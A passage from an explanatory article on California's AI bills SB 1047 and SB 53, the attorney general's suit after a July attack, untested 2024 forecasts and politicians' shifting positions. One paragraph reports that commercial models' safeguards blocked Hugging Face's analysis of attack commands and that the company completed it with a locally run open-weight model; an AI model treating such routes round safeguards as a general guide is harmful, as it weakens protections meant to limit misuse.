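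But Bonta's suit also lends some support to the opponents' argument that existing law could deal with AI harms, because he is using two general laws that were not written for AI. If he wins, courts will have shown that they can punish a careless developer without SB 1047, although only after an attack. In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Raji and Dobbe, whose work Lofgren and Eshoo had cited against the bill, had drawn a similar lesson from earlier failures.

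### Forecasts that nobody can score

SB 1047 never took effect, so its opponents' predictions about the damage it would do were never tested. SB 53 is a poor test of them, because it lacks the duties opponents feared most.

| Forecast from 2024 | Why later events do not test it |
|---|---|
| Developers would stop publishing the weights of powerful models | SB 53 does not make developers responsible for altered copies |
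| The bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI" | The harm depended on developers withholding their models because of the bill |
| The bill would hurt start-ups and push investment out of California | SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| A law for large models would give the public a false sense of security | Nobody measured public confidence before and after such a law |

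The July attack provided one piece of evidence for the opponents' argument that open-weight models help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that the company finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive material in-house. The episode does not show that SB 1047 would have made GLM 5.2 unavailable, or that releasing a much more capable model would be safe.

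### Who has changed position

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047, but after the attack its leaders called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. Khanna still prefers federal regulation. He blames the incident on reinforcement learning, a method of training models through rewards, and now wants a national institute to regulate it.

Newsom's position has also shifted, though he has not said that the veto was wrong. In November 2025, ARI quoted him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that in September 2026 he signed laws that his office described as the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. SB 1047 would have required audits of the largest developers, whereas the verification scheme he signed that month is voluntary.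 When Mission Local asked about the Hugging Face attack, his spokesperson pointed to SB 53 as the state's answer to frontier AI. His office was offering reassurance with a law that had not covered the attack, though Newsom had once warned that a law could create false confidence.

Mission Local went back to the politicians of 2024 but quoted none of the scientists who had led the rival letters. Hindsight about the veto has so far come mainly from Wiener, other legislators and safety advocates, and does not show whether Li, Stoica or LeCun now agrees with them. Among the working group's three leaders, Cuéllar has made the clearest statement since the law took effect. *Trust but Verify*, which he co-wrote, says that once-hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns". He has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047 and later advised on that report, has gone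 to OpenAI.
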